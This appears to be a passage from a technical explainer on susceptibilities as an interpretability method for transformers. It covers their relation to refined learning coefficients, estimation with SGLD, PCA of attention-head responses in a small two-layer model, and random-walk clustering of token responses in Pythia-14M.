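For a given μ′, this is largest when μ = γ/nβ. It is small in very flat directions because the average loss hardly changes, and in very steep ones because the draws hardly move. Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300, which puts the peak at a curvature of 10. A direction a hundred times steeper or flatter has about 4% of the weight of one at the peak. So if the approximation is reasonable, these two settings partly determine which features of the network a susceptibility detects. The same ratio was the threshold above which directions count toward a refined LLC.

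### The link to refined LLCs

Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the refined LLC, since the average of φ_C is the refined LLC divided by nβ. This is a useful way to think of it, but the two rates differ. When the data shift, the refined LLC changes for two reasons: the posterior changes, and the loss used to score the draws changes as well. The susceptibility includes only the first change, because φ_C always uses the original training loss. If all averages run over draws in which only C varies, then

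rate of change of the refined LLC = (nβ)²·χ + nβ·⟨ΔL(v) − ΔL(v₀)⟩

Baker and colleagues do let the observable change with the data when they derive their version of the link, and they claim only that the two quantities are related.

The second term can be as large as the first. In the example with h = 3, nβ = 4 and no spring, the first term is 16 × (−0.0625) = −1. The average of ΔL is 0.25, so the second term is +1 and the two cancel. They must cancel because the learning coefficient of a bowl with one weight is 1/2 however steep the bowl is. The shift makes the loss steeper, which offsets the effect of the draws staying closer to the centre.

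The two rates can have opposite signs. With nβ = 2 and γ = 2, the variance is again 0.25 and the susceptibility is still −0.0625, so the first term is −0.25. The second term is now +0.5, so the estimated refined LLC rises at a rate of 0.25. A negative susceptibility therefore does not mean that a component would become simpler if the token got more weight.

Elliott and Murfet write that the LLC of a regular model does not respond to changes in the data at leading order if its loss is exactly quadratic. The cancellation shows that this is correct for the LLC itself. But they reach it by setting aside the curvature term in the susceptibility, arguing that it averages to zero over the training data and carries no information about which tokens are connected to which directions. In the one-weight example, the term is −0.0625 for one token and +0.0625 for another. A term that averages to zero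 can still differ greatly between tokens, and a clustering method would use those differences.

### When the slope of the token's loss matters

The slope g drops out of the example only because the loss is a symmetric bowl and the draws are centred on its lowest point. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly for a trained transformer.

If the bowl is lopsided, the slope affects the susceptibility even at an exact minimum. With an extra term α·v³/6 in the average loss and no spring, Elliott and Murfet's expansion adds about α·g·s⁴/2 to the susceptibility. For α = 1, g = 2 and s² = 0.25, this is +0.0625, as large as the curvature effect in the table. Elliott and Murfet regard the structured susceptibilities that Baker and colleagues found as direct evidence of such cubic terms. That claim seems too strong, because differences in curvature between tokens can produce structure without any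 cubic term.

The slope also returns if the trained weights are not at a minimum. Suppose the average loss has a slope b at the centre of the draws, and ℓ − L has a slope c there. For quadratic losses, the susceptibility then gains a term

−b·c·s²

or, with many weights, −bᵀΣc. Without a spring, the draws of a quadratic loss would centre themselves on the true minimum, where b is zero. The spring holds them back towards w₀, so a fraction γ/(nβa + γ) of the original slope remains. With a = 1 and nβ = γ = 2, half of it does. If the average loss has a slope of 0.2 at the trained weights, then b = 0.1, and a token with c = 2 gains a term of −0.05. This is nearly as large as the −0.0625 that came from curvature alone.

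Because training ends only near a minimum, the slope also affects how to interpret the vectors. The term −bᵀΣc has the form of a classical influence function, which estimates the effect of a training example by combining gradients with the inverse curvature of the loss. (Using the loss on another token as the observable gives a closely related measure, the Bayesian influence function.) At an exact minimum of a quadratic loss, two tokens have similar susceptibilities because their losses curve in similar ways. Away from the minimum, similar gradients may also make their susceptibilities similar, and the susceptibilities alone don't show whether curvature or gradients are responsible.

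## Estimating susceptibilities for a trained model

A susceptibility is a covariance over weights near the trained ones, and nobody can compute it exactly for a real network. Researchers estimate it by sampling weights with SGLD and recording how the losses vary across samples. They collect the results in a *response matrix* with one row per token in context and one column per component. Baker and colleagues developed the procedure on the small two-layer transformer, and Gordon and colleagues applied it to Pythia models with a modified sampler.

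### Choose the components

Every component needs its own sampling chains, so the amount of computation depends largely on the number of components. Baker and colleagues used the 16 attention heads of the small model. Elliott and Murfet also name MLP layers and layer-norm parameters (weights that rescale the signal between layers) as natural components. Heads are useful because people already know what some of them do, but using only heads leaves out all the MLPs in a standard transformer.

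Gordon and colleagues describe their components as attention heads, but their matrices have more columns than the models have heads. They list 410 components for both Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which have 384 heads each. The other 26 would fit one MLP for each of the 24 layers, plus the two blocks of weights that convert tokens to vectors and back.

Baker and colleagues mention preliminary work suggesting that, in larger models, far fewer than all the heads would be enough, though they give no figures.

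### Choose the tokens

Adding tokens takes much less computation than adding components, because the same draws of the weights can be reused for every token and one pass over a text gives the loss at every position. Baker and colleagues took 160 texts from each dataset with 1,023 predictions per text, or 163,680 tokens in context per dataset. Many of these tokens share a topic and an author, so the number of independent examples is smaller.

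Susceptibilities also depend on how far into a text the tokens are, so a sample taken only from the openings of texts would give a different matrix. Baker and colleagues found that average susceptibilities tend to rise with the length of the context, most steeply for the second-layer heads 1:0 to 1:5 once the context is longer than about ten tokens. They have no full explanation, but one possibility is that these heads suppress induction patterns, which become more common as a text gets longer.

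### Set the sampler

In the usual form of SGLD, each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(ε/2)·( nβ·∇L(w) + γ·(w − w₀) ) + noise

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of text, ε is the step size, and the noise has variance ε for each weight. All the published per-token runs used γ = 300, batches of 16 texts, four chains and 100 draws. They differ in the other settings:

| Model | Components | Sampler | nβ | γ/nβ | Step size ε | Steps between draws |
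| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small two-layer model | 16 | SGLD | 30 | 10 | 0.001 | none listed |
| Pythia-14M | 32 | Preconditioned SGLD | 3 | 100 | 0.00001 | 55 |
| Pythia-31M | 56 | Preconditioned SGLD | 3 | 100 | 0.00001 | 120 |
| Pythia-70M | 56 | Preconditioned SGLD | 3 | 100 | 0.00001 | 200 |
| Pythia-160M | 158 | Preconditioned SGLD | 3 | 100 | 0.00001 | 140 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 | Preconditioned SGLD | 10 | 30 | 0.00001 | 160 |
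| Pythia-1.4B | 410 | Preconditioned SGLD | 10 | 30 | 0.00001 | 160 |

The step size has to balance two risks. Apart from the noise, a step multiplies the distance from w₀ in a direction of curvature μ by

1 − (ε/2)·(nβμ + γ)

With the small model's settings, this factor is 0.85 in a perfectly flat direction. It falls below −1 when μ exceeds about 123. Each step then crosses the valley and lands further from the bottom, so the chain diverges. Smaller steps prevent this, but they make successive draws more alike.

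Baker and colleagues do not list a gap between draws for the small model. If they recorded every step, 100 draws would estimate the squared distance from w₀ in a flat direction about as precisely as 16 independent draws. In a direction of curvature 10, they would be equivalent to about 34 independent draws. Gordon and colleagues run the chain for 55 to 200 steps between draws, which takes more compute but gives draws that differ more.

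They also *preconditioned* the sampler with RMSProp, a method from ordinary training. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients are usually large. A single step size can then suit weights of very different sensitivity, which helps in a larger model. Because of this scaling, the step sizes of the two samplers in the table aren't directly comparable.

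Since L is the average loss per token, nβ = 30 gives the data as much influence as 30 independent tokens would have in a Bayesian analysis, and nβ = 3 as much as three, even though the networks were trained on billions of tokens. The draws therefore stay near the trained weights in large part because of the spring.

In the bowl-shaped approximation, a direction contributes most to a susceptibility when its curvature equals γ/nβ. If preconditioning leaves the target distribution unchanged, this value is 100 for the smaller Pythia models and 30 for the two largest. A difference between Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M may therefore come partly from the settings. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that how these choices affect susceptibilities is still poorly understood.

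### Run the chains and record the losses

For each component, the sampler runs chains that start at the trained weights and change only that component's weights. Another set of chains, shared by all components, changes all the weights. At each draw, the sampler records the average loss L on a batch of training text and the loss ℓ on each chosen token.

### Combine the averages

Write φ for the rise in average loss above its value at the trained weights, and f = ℓ − L for the token's *relative loss*. Let ⟨ ⟩_C be an average over draws in which only component C moves, and ⟨ ⟩_all an average over draws in which everything moves. Baker and colleagues estimate the susceptibility as

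χ̂ = −⟨φ·f⟩_C + ⟨φ⟩_C·⟨f⟩_all

and average the result over the chains.

An ordinary covariance would end with ⟨f⟩_C. The all-weights average appears instead because of the delta function that fixes the other weights. Let Z be the integral of the unnormalized posterior over all weights, and Z_C the same integral over the weights of C alone. With the delta function included, the full-posterior average of φ·f is (Z_C/Z)·⟨φ·f⟩_C, and the average of φ is (Z_C/Z)·⟨φ⟩_C. The relative loss f has no delta function, so its average is over all the weights. The formal definition therefore equals χ̂ times Z_C/Z.

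That factor is the same for every token, so leaving it out only changes the scale of a column. Presumably this is why Elliott and Murfet call the quantity estimated in practice a "renormalized" susceptibility.

Adding and subtracting ⟨φ⟩_C·⟨f⟩_C separates the estimate into two parts:

χ̂ = −Cov_C(φ, f) + ⟨φ⟩_C·( ⟨f⟩_all − ⟨f⟩_C )

The first part is the negative of the covariance within the component's own draws. The second is the component's mean loss change multiplied by the difference between two averages of the token's relative loss. The second part was zero in the previous section's one-weight example because there were no other weights to move.

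The second part can add a pattern that all the components share. The average ⟨f⟩_all has one value per token, which is the same for every component. Each column contains this list of values multiplied by the component's mean loss change, which is normally positive. So if a prediction is unusually fragile when the whole network is disturbed, its susceptibilities can shift upwards in every column. This is an inference from the formula and was not measured in the papers.

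A simple case shows that the shared part could be large. Suppose all the losses are symmetric bowls, there is no spring, and one token's loss curves twice as much as the average in every direction. Its relative loss then equals L, up to a constant. Let λ_C be the learning coefficient of the component and λ_all that of the whole network. The average rise in L is λ_C/nβ when only C moves and λ_all/nβ when everything moves, and the variance of φ is λ_C/(nβ)². The estimate becomes

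χ̂ = ( −λ_C + λ_C·(λ_all − λ_C) ) / (nβ)²

For λ_C = 5 and λ_all = 50, the two terms in the bracket are −5 and +225. Moving the component hurts the prediction of this token more than average, so its own covariance is negative, which Baker and colleagues would read as expression. The estimate is still positive, as it would be for any other component of similar complexity.

The loss on a real token doesn't curve in proportion to the average loss, so the ratio of 45 should not be taken as typical. But the example is a reason to check the size of the second part before interpreting the sign of an estimate as the role of a single component. The same draws supply both parts, so the check needs no new sampling.

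### Standardize the matrix

The raw columns have different scales, partly because some components affect the loss more than others. Both groups therefore subtract each column's mean and divide by its standard deviation. This also removes any factor that is constant within a column, such as Z_C/Z.

A standardized value depends on the chosen tokens. A value of 2 means two standard deviations above the mean for those tokens, so including more mathematics or code can change it even if the network and the draws stay the same. Standardizing also gives every column equal weight. If a component hardly responds to the data, its column may be mostly sampling noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation makes that noise as large as the signal in other columns.

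Gordon and colleagues then subtract each row's mean, because the columns are highly correlated and a level common to all the components would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. They describe this step as equivalent to removing the first principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most. The two are exactly equivalent only if every column contributes equally to that direction.

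For the same reason, subtracting row means removes the shared part of the estimate only if that part has the same size in every standardized column. This would be nearly true if the shared part accounted for most of the variation in each column, but otherwise some of it can remain. Subtracting row means also discards any genuine response that all the components share.

### What a run costs

Baker and colleagues estimate the cost for one checkpoint as proportional to

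mC(T + kF)

Here m is the number of components, C is the number of draws (around 100), T is the compute needed for a training step, k is the number of datasets, and F is the compute needed for a forward pass, in which the network calculates predictions but no gradients. Each draw takes one sampler step and then one evaluation per dataset.

The formula is only a rough guide to the later runs. If the sampler takes 160 steps between draws, each draw requires 160T rather than T. Pythia-1.4B needs 411 runs, one for each of 410 components and one for all the weights together. With four chains per run and 16,000 steps per chain, that is about 26 million steps. The same calculation for Pythia-14M gives about 726,000 steps.

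Baker and colleagues report spending around $2,000 on one checkpoint of Pythia-410M and $5,000 on one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, covering all 384 heads in each. That is roughly $5 and $13 per head. They say that analyzing many checkpoints, spaced more widely as training goes on, typically costs about as much as training the model.

Measuring per-token values takes a lot of compute even for the small model. Baker and colleagues used 16 A100 GPUs for about 50 hours each to measure the final checkpoints, dividing each model's components among four GPUs, for a total of about 200 GPU-hours per model. Measuring dataset-level susceptibilities at 29 checkpoints of one model also took about 200 GPU-hours, using ten GPUs for about 20 hours.

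Gordon and colleagues allocated 40 H200 GPUs to each of the two largest models and 16 to each smaller one. Every run finished within five days, so the upper limits are 4,800 GPU-hours for each of the two largest models and 1,920 for each smaller one. They didn't log the exact GPU-hours.

Baker and colleagues see no theoretical or practical obstacle to estimating susceptibilities for models with 10 billion weights. Larger models need more computation, though, because they usually have more components and each step takes longer. Using only some of the heads would reduce the computation considerably, if the preliminary results on this hold up.

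### Check the estimates

One check on these estimates is the previous section's comparison, where averaged per-token values closely tracked the susceptibilities of whole datasets. The dataset values used 200 draws and batches of 64 texts, while the per-token values used 100 draws and batches of 16. Their agreement suggests that sampling noise doesn't overwhelm the averages.

It is weaker evidence about single tokens, because errors that differ from token to token largely cancel in an average over more than 100,000 tokens. It also can't show how much of the estimate is shared between components, because both parts of the formula are linear in the token's loss and the averages would agree whichever part was larger.

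Baker and colleagues also checked whether the values depend on the context as well as on the predicted token. The values for the word `to` have two separate peaks in arXiv papers, and also in code. On Hacker News, a technology forum, the susceptibility of the induction head 1:7 to a slash is typically positive inside a web address and negative between two alternatives, as in `saving/committing`. In the Enron emails, the slashes in web addresses again form a positive group. The other group, which includes slashes in dates such as `11/09/2000`, is much more common there and lies closer to zero.

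These differences are hard to explain as sampling noise, because there is no obvious reason for noise to separate slashes by their use. But they don't show that head 1:7 itself treats the slashes differently. The shared part of the estimate could also produce two peaks if one use is easier to disrupt in the rest of the network. Comparing the peaks across heads would help distinguish these explanations.

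Baker and colleagues also compared susceptibilities with the change in a token's loss when they replaced a head's output with zeros. They found almost no correlation for heads 0:0 and 1:2, on code and on mathematics, so susceptibilities don't just measure the effects of ablation. But pure noise would also be uncorrelated with those effects, so this result is informative only alongside evidence that susceptibilities have structure, such as the two kinds of slash.

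### Look for signs of a bad run

The recorded losses can reveal several failures before anybody interprets the matrix. The most obvious is a chain whose loss keeps climbing or becomes infinite. This can happen when a direction is too steep for the step size, as the formula above shows, and a smaller ε should then help. A loss that rises slowly without levelling off may instead mean that the spring is too weak, which was one of the problems Ji and colleagues had with Pythia-1B.

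Disagreement between chains is another warning sign. With four chains, one can split them into two pairs, compute the response matrix from each pair, and correlate the matching columns. If the correlation is low, the differences between tokens in that column are mostly noise, and one needs longer chains or more of them. A high correlation is less conclusive, since all the chains start at the same point and can agree just because none has moved far. It helps to discard the early draws and see whether the result changes.

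The component chains also provide an estimate of the refined LLC, nβ·⟨φ⟩_C, without extra sampling. The true coefficient cannot be negative. A clearly negative estimate means that the sampler found weights with a lower loss than the trained ones, so w₀ is not at a minimum for that text and component. It also reverses the sign of the shared part in that column, because the shared part is multiplied by ⟨φ⟩_C. A slightly negative estimate may just be noise from small batches, particularly if one evaluates the trained and sampled weights on different texts. Using the same texts for both removes much of that noise. If the estimate stays negative, the slope of the loss at w₀ is probably affecting the susceptibilities as well.

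## Reading the response matrix of a small transformer

Even for the small two-layer model, the response matrix has hundreds of thousands of rows, too many to interpret entry by entry. Baker and colleagues (ICLR 2026) summarized it with *principal component analysis* (PCA), a standard method for breaking a table into a few simple patterns. They could then check these patterns against the known roles of the model's heads.

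### How the components work

PCA writes the standardized matrix X as a sum:

X = σ₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one component. The vector u has one number per token in context, the vector v has one number per head (its *loading*), and σ sets the size of the component. The first component accounts for as much of the variance in the table as a single component can, and each later one accounts for as much as possible of what is left. A component's share of the variance is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ².

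Here is a made-up matrix with four tokens and two heads:

| Token | Head 1 | Head 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| C | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| D | −1.1 | −0.9 |

The first component has equal loadings on both heads and separates A and B from C and D. It accounts for 99% of the variance. The second has opposite loadings on the two heads and separates A and C, where head 1 has the higher value, from B and D. It accounts for only 1% of the variance but contains all the information about how the heads differ.

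A component adds the product σ·u·v to each entry, so it raises the entry when u and v are both negative. Only the sign of the product is meaningful, because reversing every sign in both u and v changes nothing.

Baker and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for factoring the matrix. Suppose we could break the data into *modes*, patterns that each link certain contexts to certain continuations. (Formally, they come from a singular value decomposition of the next-token probabilities.) Because susceptibilities are linear in the data shift, the matrix would then be the product of two tables, one for how much of each mode a shift contains and the other for how each head responds to each mode. Nobody can list the modes of real text, but PCA might recover combinations of them. It can't recover individual modes, because many pairs of tables have the same product and eight heads yield at most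 eight independent combinations.

### What all the heads share

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each dataset and analysed the two layers separately. To interpret a component, they took the tokens with the largest positive and negative numbers in u and counted how many fitted each of six patterns:

| Pattern | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Word start | A space followed by letters |
| Word part | Letters, with more of the word still to come |
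| Word end | Letters followed by a space, a bracket or a formatting token |
| Induction pattern | The second token of a pair that already occurred in the text, if it follows the first at most 5% of the time in general |
| Spacing | Spaces, tabs or line breaks |
| Right delimiter | A closing bracket, alone or in a token such as `);` |

The first three components were as follows:

| Component | Share in layer 0 | Share in layer 1 | Main contrast between tokens |
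| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word ends, induction patterns and right delimiters against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word ends against induction patterns |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Right delimiters at one end; the rest differs between layers |

The first component has nearly equal loadings on every head, so it represents a single level of response common to all the heads. If the loadings were exactly equal, these shares of the variance would imply an average correlation between two heads' columns of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1.

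Baker and colleagues interpret this component as word segmentation. Susceptibilities are broadly positive for tokens that finish a word and negative for those that start one. They point out that finding word boundaries is also one of the first problems infants solve when learning a language.

The large first component could have a less interesting explanation. Tokens that finish a word are often easy to predict, as `ength` is after `wa` and `vel`, and their losses may rise unusually sharply when the weights change. If so, the shared part of the estimate, which comes from varying the whole network, could produce a large first component by itself. Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between susceptibilities and the tokens' original losses, which is evidence against predictability as a full explanation. But the shared part depends on how much a loss rises rather than its initial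 value, so the PCA is worth repeating without that part.

In independent work on a larger model, Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues found that changes in the curvature of the model's components tracked changes in their causal effects, but this too was largely a trend common to the whole model.

### Induction heads against the rest

The second component has positive loadings on the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4, the current-token head 0:5, and the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, and negative loadings on all the other heads. Induction patterns have negative values in u, so the component lowers their susceptibilities in the first set of heads and raises them in the others. Baker and colleagues conclude that the first set, which they call the induction circuit, expresses induction patterns while the other heads suppress them, and that the roles reverse for word ends.

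This result depends on the second component, which accounts for less than 2% of the variance. In a standardized matrix, a component's typical contribution to an entry is the square root of its share of the variance, so the second component contributes about 0.14 standard deviations in layer 0 and 0.06 in layer 1, compared with nearly 1 for the first.

A pattern this small could still be real, and the best evidence that it is comes from three more training runs with different random seeds. The circuit uses different heads in each run:

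| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Baker and colleagues report that in all four runs, the heads with positive loadings are the ones in the circuit. Eight heads can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, so the match is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the usual description of an induction circuit includes only previous-token and induction heads, and the match in layer 0 depends on also counting the current-token head.

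To check how much the components vary with the choice of tokens, Baker and colleagues also repeated the analysis on ten independent samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset. They judged the variation, reported in an appendix, small enough to support their interpretations. This doesn't test the other source of error, the random draws of the weights. All the tokens share those draws, so an unlucky set could distort many rows in a similar way, and new tokens wouldn't reveal the distortion. The four runs are a better test of this error because each needed its own draws.

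A separate analysis used the susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints. The first three components accounted for 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance. The second had strong negative loadings on the multigram heads 1:0 to 1:5, while the induction heads stood out in the third. The analysis again separates the two kinds of head, this time with components that explain a larger share of the variance. This result is only partly independent of the earlier one, because a susceptibility to a dataset is an average of per-token values.

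The claim that the other heads *suppress* induction patterns has weaker support than the separation itself. PCA makes the loadings of different components orthogonal. Since the first component is nearly uniform, the loadings of the second must sum to roughly zero, so some heads will have negative loadings whether or not they suppress anything. Wang and Murfet (2026) also report in *Patterning* that before standardization every head has a positive average susceptibility to induction patterns, so the heads differ only in the size of the response. In patent texts, Baker and colleagues found that values on induction patterns shift upwards for the multigram heads and, to a lesser extent, for the induction head 1:6. If a positive value always meant suppression, 1:6 would be suppressing the pattern it is known to continue.

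Wang and Murfet describe the second component as a balance between the circuit and the rest of the model, which fits these facts better. They also found that standardizing the columns makes the separation cleaner.

### Brackets, less clearly

Five heads have positive loadings in the third component, including 0:7, 1:3 and 1:5, the three that ablations had linked to closing brackets. Right delimiters have negative entries in u in both layers, as one would expect if these heads helped predict them. Head 1:4 also has a positive loading, although ablations linked it mainly to verb-particle phrases. It also handles patterns such as `://` followed later by `/`, which one could count as a loose kind of bracketing.

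The shares are another reason for caution. The six components after the first two have an average share of 0.47% in layer 0 and 0.08% in layer 1, and the third component's shares, 0.73% and 0.11%, are not much larger. When components are close in size, a little noise can mix them. Baker and colleagues consider the link to brackets less clear than the link to induction.

### Following the vectors through training

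In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the susceptibility vectors of the same model through training. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of 13 datasets, 260,000 in all, and put the susceptibilities for all 16 heads across both layers into one matrix. At the end of training, the first three components accounted for 95.19%, 2.62% and 0.58% of the variance.

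In this combined matrix, the second component mostly separates layer 0 from layer 1. The previous-token and current-token heads have the highest loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads have the least negative loadings in layer 1. The circuit still stands out within each layer, but sorting all 16 heads by sign would put its two halves in different groups.

To see when types of token separate, Wang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all tokens that fit each pattern, using about two million tokens. These *per-pattern susceptibilities* give one curve for each head and pattern. The researchers used eight patterns. They added numbers and formatting tokens to the earlier list and also counted left brackets as delimiters.

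They also plotted the individual vectors with *UMAP*, a method for showing points with many coordinates in two or three dimensions. UMAP finds each point's nearest neighbours among the original vectors, then arranges the points to keep neighbours close together. The points formed a long, thin shape, which they coloured by token pattern and named the "rainbow serpent". Its length corresponds to the first component and its thickness to the second.

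| Training step | Latest development in the model | Susceptibility vectors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 900 | It has learned common token pairs | Types are mixed; the first component has 98.81% of the variance |
| 9,000 | Previous-token heads have begun to form | Averages have moved apart and some spaces form a separate group, but most types are still mixed |
| 17,500 | Induction heads have begun to form | Induction patterns and word ends lie on opposite sides; the shape is thicker |
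| 49,900 | Training ends | Most types occupy distinct regions |

For induction patterns, the average susceptibilities are small and negative until about step 2,000. They then rise, slowly at first and much faster from some point before step 10,000. This roughly agrees with older measurements, in which the connection between previous-token and induction heads strengthens gradually from about step 2,000 and the usual score for induction heads changes mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500. Over that interval, the second component's share of the variance among induction tokens rises from 2.3% to 6.4%. These shares are computed from the original vectors, so the thickening in the plot is not just an effect of the drawing method.

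The other three runs have a similar overall layout, although the heads that perform a given function differ from run to run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the architecture and the data largely determine this organization. But the runs share a tokenizer and a training distribution, so the same predictions are probably easy or hard in each. If the first component mainly reflects how fragile a prediction is, this would explain much of the similarity.

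### What a UMAP picture can show

It is easy to read too much into distances in a UMAP plot. *Ptolemy* (2026), which describes a system for mapping data analyses, ranks what one can infer from them. Closeness within a neighbourhood is a fairly reliable sign of similarity. A large distance suggests that two points are unlike each other but not how unlike they are, and a point's position on the page means nothing in itself. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly read the gaps between clusters as real distances.

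Apparent clusters can also mislead. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which t-SNE, a method related to UMAP, produces two clear clusters from points that are almost equally far apart. In another example, the data fall into two groups but the plot is a shapeless blob. These results are for t-SNE, but they are a good reason to check any cluster in a UMAP plot against the original vectors.

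Wang and colleagues acknowledge that UMAP distorts large-scale geometry and makes sparse and dense regions look similar. They redrew the pictures with neighbourhood sizes ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of about 8,000, and ignored any feature that didn't appear every time. They also varied how tightly UMAP could pack the points, which made little difference.

These checks guard against an unlucky setting, but they don't show that the colours are the model's own categories. The researchers chose the patterns in advance, and some of the contrast follows from the definitions. For example, `the`, `to` and `and` lie on the side opposite the induction patterns, and the definition of an induction pattern excludes all three words.

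### The spacing fin

The main new finding was a group of spaces and line breaks that sticks out from the rest of the shape like a fin. The tokens in this *spacing fin* follow other spacing tokens, and those nearer its outer edge follow more of them on average. Some come after hundreds of spaces, up to 665. The fin is already separate from the main body at step 9,000, has joined it at one end by step 17,500, and has joined it at the other by the time training finishes.

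The separation at step 9,000 remained when Wang and colleagues increased the neighbourhood size from 45 to 125. They also averaged the original susceptibilities of spacing tokens preceded by at least n spacing tokens, for n from 1 to 80, and the averages changed steadily as n increased. This check is more convincing because it doesn't involve UMAP. All four runs end with a fin, but in two of them the spacing tokens never separate from the main body during training.

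The fin disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, so the information that distinguishes its tokens must lie mainly in the later components, which together account for only 1.6% of the variance. UMAP can still show the fin, probably because a point's 45 nearest neighbours among 260,000 points have almost the same value on the first component, so small differences in other directions determine which points are neighbours. The size of the fin in the UMAP plot therefore doesn't indicate how much these tokens differ from the rest.

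Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way to count spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they have no account of how it would work. A simpler explanation is that the order along the fin could reflect the model's confidence, since another space is very likely after fifty spaces. The order could also reflect position in the text, since a token with 300 spaces before it can't be near the beginning and susceptibilities tend to rise with context length. Comparing spaces at the same position and with the same loss would help separate these explanations.

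The tokenizer probably matters too. Its vocabulary has only 5,000 tokens, so many sentences contain spaces as separate tokens, and the model has to predict them unusually often. A larger vocabulary might make the fin less prominent.

The picture also contains narrower streaks, such as capitalized words at the start of sentences, tabs in code and HTML, and numbers in mathematics problems. To find them this way, somebody has to choose a good viewing angle and notice them. Baker and colleagues don't expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models, which have many more patterns to find. Gordon and colleagues later used a clustering algorithm that works on the vectors without a picture.

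## Clustering tokens by their responses in Pythia-14M

PCA works well when a few patterns account for most of a response matrix, but it can't list the hundreds of kinds of prediction that a language model might distinguish. Gordon and colleagues (ICML 2026) wrote a clustering algorithm to find them and applied it to Pythia-14M. Their matrix has 780,000 rows, one for each token in context, and 32 columns, one for each component.

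They first standardize the columns and subtract the row means, as described earlier. Without the second step, a single principal component accounts for 71% of the variance. After the subtraction, two tokens in context are close if the same components respond to both of them unusually strongly or weakly.

### Turning the rows into a graph

Gordon and colleagues treat each token in context as a node in a graph and connect it to its 45 nearest neighbours. A connection between x and y has the weight

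w(x, y) = exp( −‖x − y‖² / (σ_x·σ_y) )

where σ_x is the distance from x to its 45th neighbour. This scale adapts to how crowded the region is. If all the distances in one region are twice as large as in another, the σ's are twice as large too, and the weights come out the same. A sparse group can therefore count as a cluster just as easily as a dense one.

A good cluster in such a graph has many connections inside it and few that lead out. *Conductance* measures this. For a set of nodes S, let the volume be the sum of the connection weights at each of its nodes, so that a connection inside S counts twice, once from each end. Then

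conductance(S) = (weight of the connections leaving S) / (volume of S)

If S has more than half of the graph's total volume, the denominator is the volume of the remaining nodes instead. The result lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 for a random set of nodes in a large graph.

In a graph of two triangles, a–b–c and d–e–f, joined by an edge from c to d, let every edge have weight 1. The triangle a–b–c has three edges inside it, which add 6 to its volume, and one leading out, which adds 1, so its conductance is 1/7, or about 0.14. No edge joins a and d, so all their edges lead out of the pair and its conductance is 1.

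### Finding clusters with random walks

A set of 780,000 nodes has too many subsets to compute the conductance of each, so the algorithm needs a way to propose candidates. Gordon and colleagues adapted a method by Reid Andersen, Fan Chung and Kevin Lang, which uses *personalized PageRank*. A random walker starts at one node and repeatedly moves along a randomly chosen connection, but at each step has a fixed chance of jumping back to the start. The share of time the walker spends at each node ranks the nodes by how closely they are tied to the starting point. The algorithm then goes down this ranking, adding one node at a time, and keeps the set with the lowest conductance.

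For the two triangles, suppose the walker starts at a and jumps back half the time:

| Node added | Share of time spent there | Conductance of the set so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 58% | 1 |
| c | 19% | 3/5 |
| b | 18% | 1/7 |
| d | 4% | 1/2 |
| e | 1% | 1 |

The lowest value comes after three nodes, so the method returns the triangle a–b–c. Gordon and colleagues use a much smaller chance of jumping back, 0.001, which lets the walk spread further. They also use an approximation that ignores nodes the walk hardly ever reaches, and chose its settings so that about 10,000 nodes get a rank. The whole procedure is as follows:

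1. Pick a random starting node from those not yet crossed off, and rank the nodes around it.
2. Find the point in the ranking where the conductance is lowest.
3. If the resulting set contains more than 99% of the ranked nodes, reject it and cross off all the ranked nodes.
4. If the set has fewer than 20 nodes, cross off only the starting node.
5. Otherwise, record the set as a cluster and cross off its members.
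6. Repeat until fewer than 0.1% of the nodes are left.

The third step deals with the dense main body of the data. Inside a large, evenly filled region, the nodes the walk reaches form a rough ball. The volume of a ball grows faster than its boundary, so the conductance keeps falling to the end of the ranking. The best cut is then the edge of the walk, which doesn't reflect any structure in the data. Most early starting points fall in such regions. Once the algorithm has excluded them, later walks start nearer the outside, where the smaller groups are.

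These rules limit the size of the clusters the algorithm can find. A cluster must have at least 20 members, and it can't have many more than 10,000, because the walk would stop before reaching its edge. The upper limit may be why the full stops that end ordinary sentences are visible as a region in the UMAP plot but do not form a cluster, since there are probably too many of them.

The published steps also set no fixed upper limit on conductance. A cluster's conductance only has to be the lowest in its ranking, so a recorded cluster could still be poorly separated. A rejected walk crosses off everything it ranked, which can remove a small cluster near the main body before any walk starts there. A run with different random starting points could therefore give a somewhat different list. Gordon and colleagues report that the results are robust to reasonable changes in the number of neighbours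 and in a conductance threshold, but the published steps don't include such a threshold.

### What the clusters contain

The algorithm found 510 clusters with an average of 976 members, or about 498,000 memberships in total. At most 64% of the tokens in context are therefore in a cluster, and the share is lower if clusters overlap. Gordon and colleagues say that each token belongs to exactly one cluster, but the published algorithm only stops clustered nodes from serving as starting points, so a later walk could include them again.

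The average cluster size is probably not typical. Of the twelve clusters that Gordon and colleagues show in detail, nine have fewer than 350 members, while the largest, a cluster of prepositions, has 7,071.

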